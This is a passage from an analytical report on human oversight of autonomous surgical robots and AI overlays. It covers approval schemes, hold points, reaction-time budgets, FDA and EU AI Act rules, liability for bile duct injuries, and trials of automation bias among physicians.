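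Step-by-step approval lets the surgeon judge each step from the latest image, but it is slow. If a procedure has 100 steps and each approval takes 10 seconds, the approvals add about 17 minutes, nearly half the length of the prostate procedure. As with overlays, the surgeon's attention is likely to fade after a long run of good steps.

Even if surgeons approve steps frequently, they may not catch enough errors. If each of the 17 gallbladder steps had a 1% chance of an error that the robot doesn't correct, about 16% of operations would include at least one. If surgeons caught 40% of these errors, roughly the share of wrong incision lines they rejected in the Morais experiment, about 10% of operations would still include an error they missed. Surgeons can also approve a series of steps that each look reasonable but lead towards the wrong duct.

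It probably makes more sense to approve the strategy first and then add hold points before the irreversible steps. In the gallbladder procedure, the surgeon can usually remove a misplaced clip but can't undo a cut. There are two structures to cut, so a hold point before each cut would add only two approvals.

This is harder in the prostate procedure because every cut is irreversible. The hold points there could come at the start of each phase. The operator already stopped before the first two phases to touch the site of the first planned cut, and corrected the registration by up to 3 mm. Without that stop, the robot would have made the whole series of cuts in slightly the wrong place.

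Some systems may require the surgeon's continuous approval. Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot* mentions that a foot pedal operates the cutting in Monogram's autonomous knee system. If the saw runs only while the surgeon presses the pedal, the surgeon can stop it by lifting a foot. This safeguard is useful, but a surgeon can keep pressing the pedal while looking at something else.

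### Why taking over is hard

Surgeons who operate by hand know what movement they intended, so they notice quickly when the instrument does something different. A supervisor has to work out the robot's planned action before judging whether it is going wrong. Cho and colleagues describe a paradox in which effective oversight becomes both more important and more difficult as robots become more autonomous.

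To take over from the robot, the surgeon also needs to know where both instruments are, what they are holding and which steps are complete. Stopping the robot can be dangerous if it is holding a bleeding vessel closed. In the prostate system, software switches the 80-watt cutting current on and off, so an emergency stop would have to switch off the current as well as halt the movement. Otherwise the tip could keep burning the same spot.

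The takeover is much slower if the team has to remove the robot to reach the patient. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* describes simulated cardiac arrests with robots that surgeons control directly. Teams took 20.8 seconds on average to detach a da Vinci robot and 41.0 seconds to detach another system. A patient losing 300 mL of blood a minute would lose about 100 mL while the team detached the first robot and 205 mL while it detached the second. Over three rounds of training, the average time before the team began chest compressions fell from 58.2 to 31.8 seconds. These simulations did not test whether anyone would notice an autonomous robot's mistake.

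Much of the thinking about how to supervise autonomous surgical robots comes from driving. Devgan compares supervised cataract surgery to sitting in a Tesla on autopilot. Cho and colleagues point out that designers of automated cars use driver monitoring and staged handovers to keep people ready to take control. Surgical robots could use both, but results from driving may not carry over. A driver can often make the situation safe by braking, whereas a surgeon who stops a robot after it has cut an artery still has to control the bleeding.

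### A time budget at 5 mm per second

The distance a tool travels before it stops is its speed multiplied by the time the surgeon and robot take to stop it. The table uses the prostate robot's speed of 5 mm per second. The times are assumed for illustration.

| | Surgeon watching closely | Surgeon looking back from another screen |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 0.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Understand what is happening | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
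| Decide to stop | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Press the stop button | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot comes to rest | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| **Total** | **1.7 s** | **4.6 s** |
| **Distance travelled** | **8.5 mm** | **23 mm** |

If a blood vessel is 5 mm straight ahead, the tool reaches it in one second, so both surgeons react too late. Hubschman puts human reaction time at 250 milliseconds, in which the tool would travel only 1.25 mm. But people can realistically react that fast only when they are waiting for a particular signal and already know what to do.

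The same calculation limits the robot's speed. With the surgeon who is watching closely, the robot can move at no more than 5 / 1.7, or about 2.9 mm per second, when the vessel is 5 mm away. At 2 mm, the limit is about 1.2 mm per second. A robot could move slowly near vessels and faster elsewhere, so the whole operation need not take much longer.

A tool usually won't head straight for the vessel. If its path slants towards the vessel by 10°, the gap closes at 5 × sin 10°, or about 0.9 mm per second, and the surgeon has nearly six seconds to react. However, a slight slant is harder to see, so the surgeon may not notice it until most of that time has passed.

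A registration error can remove most of the time a surgeon has to stop the tool. If the screen shows a 5 mm gap but the registration is off by 3 mm in the wrong direction, the real gap is 2 mm and the tool crosses it in 0.4 seconds. If tissue hides the vessel, the first visible sign of a mistake may be bleeding, when it is too late to prevent the injury.

Devgan expects that some surgeons will supervise robots from thousands of miles away. If the tool moves at 5 mm per second, a 0.2-second delay in the connection would let it travel only 1 mm further, much less than it travels while a person thinks. The bigger drawback is that a remote surgeon can't step up to the operating table if stopping the robot isn't enough.

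For the last few millimetres, the robot needs limits that work without a human decision. Hubschman says that Polaris can react in under 20 milliseconds. At 5 mm per second, it would move less than 0.1 mm in that time. But a fast reaction only helps if the system detects that something is wrong.

### Which safeguards fail when the registration is wrong

A forbidden zone is a region that the software does not let the tool enter. The knee robot has such zones, based on the CT scan, to protect the soft tissue around the joint. Cho and colleagues note that such zones require accurate registration. If the registration error is larger than the zone's margin around a nerve, the tool can enter the nerve while the software still places it outside the zone.

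Designers can make the zone larger where the anatomy is less certain. Cho and colleagues describe a method for brain surgery that combines uncertainty about where a structure's edge lies with a prediction of how far the brain will shift. This should help with uncertainty designers have anticipated, but not with a patient's head slipping unnoticed in its clamp.

A preview of the robot's next movement gives the surgeon time to notice if the path leads to the wrong structure. But if the preview appears only on the old scan, the path will look correct even when the registration is wrong. A preview drawn over the live image is better because the surgeon may see that the path doesn't match the tissue.

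With confidence-based control, the robot does less by itself as its confidence falls. In work on a soft tissue robot that Cho and colleagues cite, this reduced the operator's working time compared with manual control. But as with a closed-loop pump, the person gets control back when the task is hardest. The robot can also be confident and wrong, for example if it recognises the tissue clearly but has the wrong position for it. Cho and colleagues recommend that a drop in registration quality should automatically reduce confidence in the later steps. The prostate robot doesn't yet account for uncertainty when it pushes tissue, so it selects the most likely push even if none of the 1,000 is good.

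A force limit stops the robot when it meets too much resistance. The limit doesn't require a scan, so it still works when the registration is wrong. It suits a drill or an arm that pushes tissue aside, but it would be much less useful for the prostate robot's cutting tip, because an electric current can cut soft tissue with very little force.

Live sensing can also reduce dependence on an old scan. Polaris continuously images the eye with a camera and a light-based scanner that captures tissue below the surface, so its limits can follow the tissue as it moves. The system still has to identify the tissue correctly and locate its arms relative to the camera.

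Hospitals should look for safeguards that fail for different reasons. If a forbidden zone and a preview are based on the same scan, one registration error can make both fail, but a force limit or a live image might still reveal the problem.

Keeping the surgeon's hands involved may also help. Cho and colleagues cite a system in which the surgeon and robot share control while drilling screw holes in the spine. The surgeon sees the planned path and feels feedback through the controls, and the system models where the surgeon is looking. This shared control outperformed both full human control and full robot control.

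Another option is to start with tasks in which mistakes are obvious and easy to fix, such as controlling the camera. If the camera points the wrong way, the surgeon sees this immediately and can pause. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a system controlled the camera throughout complete operations in living subjects. It gave surgeons a better view than human assistants did, and the surgeons reported a lower workload.

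### A checklist for robot malfunctions

Once a team knows a robot has a fault, a checklist can help them fix it. *Robotic Malfunction Checklist* (Desir, Gopal and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this with 31 trainee and senior surgeons. The researchers used operating-room recordings and service records to identify the most common malfunctions of the da Vinci Xi, a robot that the surgeon controls directly. They then simulated malfunctions and gave one group the checklist, while the other used its usual methods.

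The clearest benefit was for the third fault, which the checklist group resolved 43% faster. For a fault that normally takes five minutes to fix, that would save just over two minutes. The checklist group also reported lower workload on most measures and more confidence in handling malfunctions during real operations. The trial was small, and 43% was its most striking result, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

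A simulator is a sensible place to test such a checklist, because real injuries from these faults are very rare. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) combined earlier studies and found malfunction-related injuries in about one in 10,000 operations. Most surgeons will therefore get little practice with serious malfunctions, which is a good reason to give them written instructions.

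The result doesn't carry over directly to autonomous robots. The checklist helps with faults in the equipment, whereas an autonomous robot can be in perfect working order and still cut the wrong duct. In that case, the surgeon first has to notice the mistake. Researchers could test this in the same kind of simulator by making a robot drift slowly towards an artery and measuring how far it gets before the surgeon stops it.

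## Who must check, and who is liable when a check fails?

If a surgeon is too slow to stop a drifting robot during an operation, the patient may be injured and sue, and a court then has to decide who should have prevented the injury. US and EU law regulate AI products and, to a lesser extent, the hospitals that use them. Neither generally requires a particular person to check each output before somebody acts on it, but after an injury, lawyers will probably ask whether the surgeon checked.

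### The US exemption for advice that clinicians can review

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients usually counts as a medical device, which puts it under FDA oversight. Congress exempted some decision software in 2016. In guidance issued in January 2026, FDA (2026) explains the four conditions that exempt software has to meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
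2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not direct their decision.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The software should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected values in the patient's data.

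However, FDA does not consider software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for the review. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The 2022 guidance treated time-critical use as a failure of the third condition, but FDA's March webinar slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), confirm that it now belongs under the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's overall approach has not changed, and that it still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

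In FDA's examples, software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, to help with planning, can fall outside device rules. Device rules apply to software that predicts death during an operation from near real-time measurements, so that staff can step in immediately, and to software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. FDA does not say where between 24 hours and 90 days the cutoff is.

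Almost any AI that advises a clinician during a procedure is therefore a device. An overlay fails the first condition because it analyses images, and the Hypotension Prediction Index fails it because it analyses a pressure wave. Even software that used only typed-in facts would fail the fourth condition if it was meant for urgent decisions. But software that reads a ward patient's daily blood results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt. An anaesthetist who relied on that software while a patient was bleeding would be using a tool that FDA had never reviewed for that purpose.

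FDA therefore oversees a product more closely when clinicians don't have time to check its advice. This makes sense, but FDA's review doesn't replace the missing check, because it takes place before sale and doesn't cover the product's output for a particular patient.

### Stricter review for surgical AI

Some surgeons want the FDA to treat surgical AI more strictly than diagnostic software. *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a working draft by Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, argues that software guiding an irreversible action leaves no time to cross-check a wrong recommendation. It proposes three risk tiers. Planning software without live guidance would be low risk and get a quicker review. Most live guidance would be moderate risk and need clinical studies and tests of how people use it. Autonomous systems and AI that guides surgeons around critical anatomy would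 be high risk and need randomised trials.

The draft's categories need clearer boundaries. An overlay that marks the bile duct could count as live guidance or as guidance around critical anatomy, and the high-risk examples include Versius, a robot that the surgeon controls directly. But the distinction between reversible and irreversible steps is a good one, and it is missing from FDA's four conditions.

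Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include final guidance on applications to sell AI devices and on managing those devices afterwards. The agency also wants to finalise its September 2026 draft guidance on applications for surgical robots and to draft advice on generative AI. These documents are mainly for manufacturers, so they are unlikely to settle who in the operating theatre should check what.

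### What the EU asks of manufacturers and hospitals

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. *Article 14* of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, stop the system in a safe state, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

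Awareness of automation bias may not help much. The physicians in Essen noticed many of the bad radiotherapy outlines but left most of the error uncorrected. A manufacturer could warn about automation bias in the manual without making wrong outlines easier to spot.

Article 14 sets a strict rule for verifying individual outputs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act has no equivalent rule for a surgeon who is about to cut beside an artery. It might be reasonable to require a second opinion before an irreversible cut, although requiring two people to confirm every frame of a surgical video would be absurd.

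Hospitals have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 26*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove that anyone oversees the system. A hospital needs to be able to show who reviews the output, when they should intervene, whom they call and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

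The meaning of "human oversight" is still unclear. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* that it could mean verifying the outputs or making sure that the whole system works properly, for example by reviewing its logs. A hospital that chose the second meaning could argue that it complied even if nobody had checked the output that injured a patient.

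### The rules for medical devices start in 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them until 2 August 2028. It also lets manufacturers keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before then, without extra obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. In 2029, a hospital could therefore buy a new unit of a model that was never designed to meet Article 14. This exemption gives manufacturers a reason to delay redesigns, even those that would make a product easier to supervise.

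The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff about AI. Hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The rules may change again before 2028. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip parts of the AI Act because medical device law already protects patients equally well. The Commission could limit Article 14, but Shojaei and colleagues found no specific requirement for human oversight in device law, so it should be hard to argue that device law offers equivalent protection. It cannot limit hospitals' duties under Article 26 in this way.

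A revision of EU device law could add rules on human oversight in hospitals. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) makes the industry's case for one set of rules for medical devices instead of two overlapping ones. The Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that members also want rules for hospitals on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. This is the committee's position and not yet law.

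### What 1,401 reports and 182 recalls can't show

In the same investigation that covered the TruDi lawsuits, Reuters counted 1,401 reports to the FDA since 2021 involving devices on the agency's list of AI products. Researchers have also linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of the device's authorisation.

These numbers are a good reason to watch new devices closely but, like the TruDi reports, they don't measure the risk to a patient or establish that AI was at fault. The share of early recalls is also hard to interpret. A device authorised ten months ago can only have been recalled in its first year, so the share will be higher if many of the devices are new. An early recall may also mean that the manufacturer found a fault quickly.

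The counts are even less informative about human checking. Suppose an overlay is wrong in 1,000 operations. Surgeons catch the error in 400 of them, and 10 of the other 600 patients are injured. If staff recognise the AI's role in three of those injuries and report them, the FDA receives three reports. It would also receive three reports if surgeons had caught 900 of the errors and staff had recognised and reported three such injuries among the other 100 patients. To tell these situations apart, hospitals would have to record the errors that surgeons caught, even though these usually harm nobody.

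Shojaei and colleagues explain that EU device law requires manufacturers to report significant increases in minor incidents and expected side effects, which can reveal a problem before it causes serious harm. But manufacturers depend on hospitals to notice and record these incidents.

### One bile duct injury, three defendants

The fullest account of liability for surgical AI is *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons. It describes a hypothetical case in which mistakes by a developer, a hospital and a surgeon combine to injure a patient's bile duct. There are few court decisions so far, and the TruDi suits have not settled who is responsible, but the hypothetical case shows how the arguments could go.

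Suppose a surgeon is removing a badly inflamed gallbladder. The overlay labels the main bile duct as the gallbladder's own duct, and the surgeon cuts it. The patient sues all three parties.

The claim against the surgeon is malpractice, meaning that the surgeon harmed the patient by falling below the standard of care. The standard is what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done in similar circumstances. The patient's lawyer would argue that a competent surgeon confirms the critical view of safety before cutting, whatever the screen shows. Hashimoto and colleagues note that courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool. Judges have held doctors liable for relying on faulty software or guidelines because the doctors should have verified critical information themselves.

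The surgeon's lawyer could reply that the inflammation hid the anatomy and that the wrong label looked plausible. The lawyer might also cite the Morais experiment, in which surgeons accepted three in five of the wrong suggestions. That would help show that the mistake was understandable, but a court judges a surgeon by what a competent surgeon should do, and that standard may be higher than most surgeons can meet with a still image.

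The developer could be liable for a defective design, for example if it trained the model on too few patients with inflamed gallbladders or didn't test it properly. It could also be liable for failing to warn surgeons that the overlay was unvalidated for these patients. Its lawyers would say that it had excluded severe inflammation in the instructions and told surgeons to confirm the anatomy. That defence would be stronger if the warning appeared on the screen rather than on page 60 of a manual.

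The hospital could be negligent if it never tested whether the system suited its patients, missed a software update or kept using a system that was performing badly. The hospital would argue that it bought an authorised product, trained its surgeons and had no sign of trouble. To prove this, it would need records of its monitoring. Its contract with the developer may also contain a disclaimer or a promise by one party to cover the other's losses, so the party that pays may not be the one that could most easily have prevented the injury.

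A court could hold more than one of them liable. The surgeon would probably have the weakest defense if the critical view was incomplete, and the developer would if it knew about the problem with inflamed gallbladders and gave no clear warning.

### Blamed for following the AI, or for ignoring it

Now suppose the overlay correctly labels the main bile duct, but the surgeon has already decided that it is the gallbladder's duct, dismisses the label and cuts. Hashimoto and colleagues use a similar example to illustrate confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence that contradicts what one already believes. The patient's lawyer can then show the court a recording with the correct label on the screen.

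The surgeon's best defence may be that the system often gave false alarms. If four out of five warnings are wrong, as they could be for the Johns Hopkins alignment checker in routine use, a surgeon may reasonably ignore one that conflicts with everything else they can see. The surgeon had no way to be sure that this warning was correct, although the court now knows it was.

Following standard practice may not protect the surgeon either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged hypothetical cases. When the patient did badly, doctors who had rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame than those who had accepted it. Jurors might judge differently, because they hear evidence and a judge's instructions. But if surgeons risk blame either way, they can't reduce their legal risk just by always following the AI or always ignoring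 it. Confirming the anatomy independently and recording how they did so is better protection.

### Does the human check only move the blame?

Critics of human oversight argue that it can let the developer that sells an unreliable tool and the hospital that installs it avoid responsibility by blaming the surgeon who was supposed to catch its mistakes. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once a human is overseeing it.

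The FDA assumes that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice, whereas courts have expected doctors to verify critical information independently. Both positions can be reasonable, since a surgeon can often check the anatomy without understanding the software. But if a tool is useful because the surgeon can't see the anatomy, as with navigation near a buried nerve, the surgeon may have neither the time nor the means to verify its output. Blaming the surgeon would then do little to prevent similar injuries.

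It would also be a mistake to excuse surgeons altogether. In the intensive care simulation, doctors stopped 83% of the dangerous doses, so a human check can make treatment much safer when the error is large and there is time to think. Surgeons are also often the only people who can see that an outline doesn't match the tissue, and possible liability gives them a reason to look. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, surgeons generally accept ultimate responsibility for the patient.

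One alternative is to make the institution prove that its oversight works. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a proposal by a researcher named Green to make institutions justify and evaluate their use of AI and submit it to democratic review. A hospital could apply part of this idea by testing whether surgeons catch planted errors in a simulator before it names them as the safeguard. If they missed most of the errors, the hospital would have to change the display, add another check or not use the tool. Surgeons would still have to check the tool during operations, because no committee can see the screen then, but it would be harder to blame a surgeon for missing an error that most colleagues also miss.

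### What hospitals should do after installation

Acceptance testing measures how a tool performs at the start. Hashimoto and colleagues want a committee of clinicians, AI experts and patients to oversee all of a hospital's AI tools after that, because separate departments may not notice risks they share. They recommend regular audits, a plan for responding to incidents, and a senior officer who can withdraw a tool that performs badly. They also suggest that someone monitor how staff use AI day to day, much as hospital pharmacists monitor the use of drugs. The rules should also cover tools the hospital never installed, such as a general-purpose chatbot that a surgeon asks for a chemotherapy dose.

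Credentials for using AI would differ from those for a new instrument. Surgeons learn to use a stapler mainly through practice, but practice with an AI that is usually right gives them little experience of its failures. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore recommend certified training on a tool's known failures, its limits and when to override it. The certificate would show that a surgeon can catch errors only if the training included a test with wrong outputs.

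Shojaei and colleagues suggest a light record-keeping routine in which staff note the AI's output, whether they overrode it and a brief reason. They developed this for prostate scans, where staff can enter these details in the radiology department's existing software. In surgery, accepting an AI overlay may leave no record, because the surgeon carries on cutting. A hospital would need to save the video with the overlay and review a sample of operations afterwards.

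Someone has to find out later which outputs were right, because the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether staff caught the AI's errors. Suppose two hospitals each override 20 of 1,000 outputs, and 25 outputs are wrong at each. Staff at the first hospital override 20 of the wrong outputs, while staff at the second override 20 correct ones and accept all 25 errors. Asking staff for a written reason only when they reject the AI's output could also make accepting it the easier choice.

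The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs looks too short for surgery. Erin Ralph, one of the TruDi patients, had her operation in June 2022 and first went to court 14 months later. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have had none from her operation by then. The Act allows longer storage, and hospitals would be wise to keep logs for at least as long as a patient can sue.

Once the Act's rules apply, a hospital in the EU must immediately inform the manufacturer and the authorities of a serious incident. Under existing device law, the manufacturer has up to 10 days to report a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. Shojaei and colleagues advise staff to preserve the images and AI outputs and not to attempt local fixes during the investigation. If the tool may be dangerous, switching it off protects patients without altering the evidence.

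In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance asking hospitals to govern their AI tools, monitor quality, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. In England, a long-standing NHS standard for installing health software, DCB0160, requires a log of hazards and a named clinical safety officer. Both the guidance and the standard deal mainly with how the organisation manages risk, and leave the hospital to decide who checks an AI tool's output during treatment.

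All of this takes money and expertise. Hashimoto and colleagues expect that many hospitals will struggle to do it alone, and suggest sharing the work with specialty societies and insurers. Pooled records would also help with rare errors, which a single hospital might see only once in several years.

### What patients should be told

Before an operation, a surgeon has to explain its nature, benefits, risks and alternatives so that the patient can give informed consent. Hashimoto and colleagues think the surgeon should also explain what the AI does, whether it advises, guides or carries out part of the procedure, and how the surgeon can override it. The patient should hear about the risks of malfunction, bias and loss of privacy, what would change without AI, and how much training and experience the surgeon has with the system.

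These are ethical recommendations more than settled legal duties. The Joint Commission's guidance also favours telling patients when AI directly affects their care. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to inform people about AI-assisted decisions, but that duty applies to a separate list of uses, which generally doesn't include medical devices.

How much detail is useful to a patient depends on the tool. A patient probably doesn't need a long explanation of software that counts instruments if a nurse counts them too. But they would want to know that a robot will make some of the cuts by itself, or that an experimental overlay will guide the surgeon near the optic nerve. If the hospital also wants to use the patient's video to train future models, it should explain this separately, because agreeing to an operation is different from agreeing to share data.

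Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that if hospitals introduce certification, an uncertified surgeon who doesn't tell the patient could breach the duty of informed consent, even if the operation met the standard of care. This would give surgeons a clear rule, but patients might take the certificate as proof that the surgeon will catch the AI's mistakes.

Surgeons should be careful about reassuring patients with "I will be checking the AI throughout," because few hospitals have measured how often their surgeons catch a wrong overlay. It would be more accurate to tell the patient that the overlay can be wrong, that the surgeon will confirm the anatomy before cutting, and that neither the surgeon nor the software catches every error.

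## Which structured checking procedures have been proposed, and do they work?

Researchers and professional groups have proposed procedures to catch more of the AI errors that surgeons miss, ranging from extra items in the surgical time-out to automatic second opinions, but they have tested very few of them. The most encouraging result comes from a randomised trial in which warnings from other AI models improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Nobody has shown that any of these procedures prevents injuries during treatment.

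### Is training enough?

Training is the simplest remedy because it adds nothing to the operation itself. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of whether doctors with AI training still follow wrong advice. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

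*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Half of the physicians got the original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

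| | Original suggestions | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians who saw flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors.

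Automation bias may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison group had good AI advice on all six cases. A physician who spotted every planted error would still have had to solve three cases without help. The trial also had no untrained group, so we can't tell from it whether the course helped. It does suggest that hospitals can't rely on training alone, since physicians still made too many errors after 20 hours of it. Patel, who writes a newsletter on AI in healthcare, draws the less safe conclusion that training doesn't prevent automation bias.

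### AI items in the briefing and time-out

Before an operation, the team could hold a time-out to state which AI tool it will use, the tool's known errors and who may switch it off. This would mainly prevent people from using a tool outside its limits. No published study appears to have tested a time-out designed for AI. Existing advice is more general. Hassan, Coert and colleagues (2026), in *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, used an expert panel to agree on 19 items under broad themes such as model design, safety and fairness. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* advises clinicians to confirm the algorithm's version and check whether anyone has validated it.

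Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for the operating theatre in *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*. They interviewed 20 theatre staff, half of them surgeons, and held group discussions with six patients, though the paper's abstract gives slightly higher numbers. As a concrete example, they showed participants GoNoGoNet, an AI that marks "Go" and "No-Go" areas for dissection during gallbladder surgery.

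SMART-OR covers what happens before, during and after a hospital introduces a tool. Surgeons learn how the developers trained and tested it, where it fails and when to override it. Nurses practise setting it up outside the theatre and get quick-reference cards for faults. Support staff attend every operation for the first two weeks and stay within a few minutes' reach for the next two weeks. They then hold scheduled check-ins until week eight, and the hospital's regular IT service takes over from the third month.

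This is sensible, but it is based on what participants thought would work. Lia and colleagues are still validating the framework, and their preprint still has a placeholder, "XX hours", for the engineers' training time. Intensive support will help more with cable and software faults than with a wrong outline that nobody notices.

One surgeon in the interviews worried about being falsely reassured by a "Go" area and then injuring the bile duct. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* gives some support for this. When researchers ran GoNoGoNet on videos of 11 operations with bile duct injuries, some of the movements that caused the injuries were inside "Go" areas. A briefing should therefore make clear that a "Go" label doesn't mean an area is safe to cut.

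*First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest procedure to an AI time-out in real operations. It covers eight operations by the London pituitary team, who first practised on a simulator and had a standard briefing on the system's purpose, output and limits. Immediately before each operation, staff checked the video input, start-up, overlay, controls and delay. The AI display then stayed off until someone pressed a foot pedal.

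The same start-up fault disabled the system before two of the eight operations, both on the same day, so the surgeons operated without it. In the other six, there were no AI-related complications and the system did not significantly distract the surgeon. A start-up check is clearly worth doing to catch such failures, but it would not detect a system that runs but draws the wrong outline.

The paper also gives accuracy figures that a briefing could use. In tests before the trial, the model marked only 13.6% of the area that doctors had labelled as carotid artery. The screen can show a confidence percentage, but the software calculates it only from the area it has outlined, so a missed stretch of artery doesn't lower the score. The briefing would need to tell the team something like "this system often misses the carotid arteries, so a blank area may still contain one". Khan and colleagues also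 retrained the model with data from each new patient. That may have improved it, but the version therefore changed from one operation to the next, which is a good reason to state the version aloud.

The team should also agree on who can switch the tool off. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that AI decisions could confuse people about who is in charge. Under a simple rule, anyone could ask for the display to be switched off, and the surgeon would do so before discussing the request.

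Three short statements might add 30 seconds to a time-out that averages 61 seconds. The team will probably start to recite them without thinking, since German teams went through every item on their checklist and still missed almost half of the planted errors. It would be better to cover the tool's limits in the briefing, when there is more time, and use the time-out to mention only what is different about this patient.

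*Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery* describes AI tools that could take over some of the matching by comparing the consent form, scans and surgical plan and flagging any mismatch before the incision. This use is promising because a name or a side of the body either matches across all three or doesn't, but the tools still need rigorous validation.

### Stopping before a step that nobody can undo

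A hold point can catch an error that arises an hour after the time-out. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, argue that once AI recommends or carries out surgical actions, a person's ability to recognise a failure, interrupt the system and rescue the patient in time matters most.

The best-studied hold point is the critical view of safety in gallbladder surgery. The gallbladder review describes an AI that assessed in real time whether the surgeon had achieved this view in 40 planned operations. Its assessment matched the surgeon's in 33 of the 34 operations where the surgeon considered the view complete, and in all six where the surgeon considered it incomplete.

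The study included only six incomplete views, so the true rate at which the AI recognises one could plausibly be as low as 54%. The researchers also used the surgeon's own judgement as the correct answer. If a surgeon had mistaken the main bile duct for the gallbladder's duct and the AI had agreed, they would have counted that as a success.

A hold point also fails if surgeons don't stop. In one set of 431 videos of gallbladder surgery, only about 4% showed a complete critical view. When three hospitals introduced software that scores the quality of the view, 15 of 18 surgeons improved. The study had no comparison group and did not show fewer injuries.

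Hold points seem to work best when they require a new measurement. A second scan showed that a radiotherapy patient's stomach had moved, and touching the site of the first planned cut revealed the prostate robot's registration error. Looking again at the same screen would have revealed neither problem. A team can touch a landmark before every irreversible step because it takes seconds, but a scan takes minutes and is practical before only a few.

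### Deciding before the AI does

Patel proposes hiding the AI's recommendation until the clinician has documented their own view, so that the recommendation does not influence the judgement meant to test it.

Indirect evidence supports having clinicians decide on a treatment before they see the AI's advice. Intensive care doctors who chose a dose first stopped most of the AI's dangerous recommendations, although the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Leivaditis and colleagues describe another study, in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases and could revise their ratings after seeing an expert's answer. They withdrew their approval in 7.57% of ratings and added it in 2.59%. The surgeons had evidently accepted some plausible but wrong reasoning until they had something to compare it with. A surgeon's own written plan could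 also provide that comparison, though it would be a weaker standard than an expert's answer.

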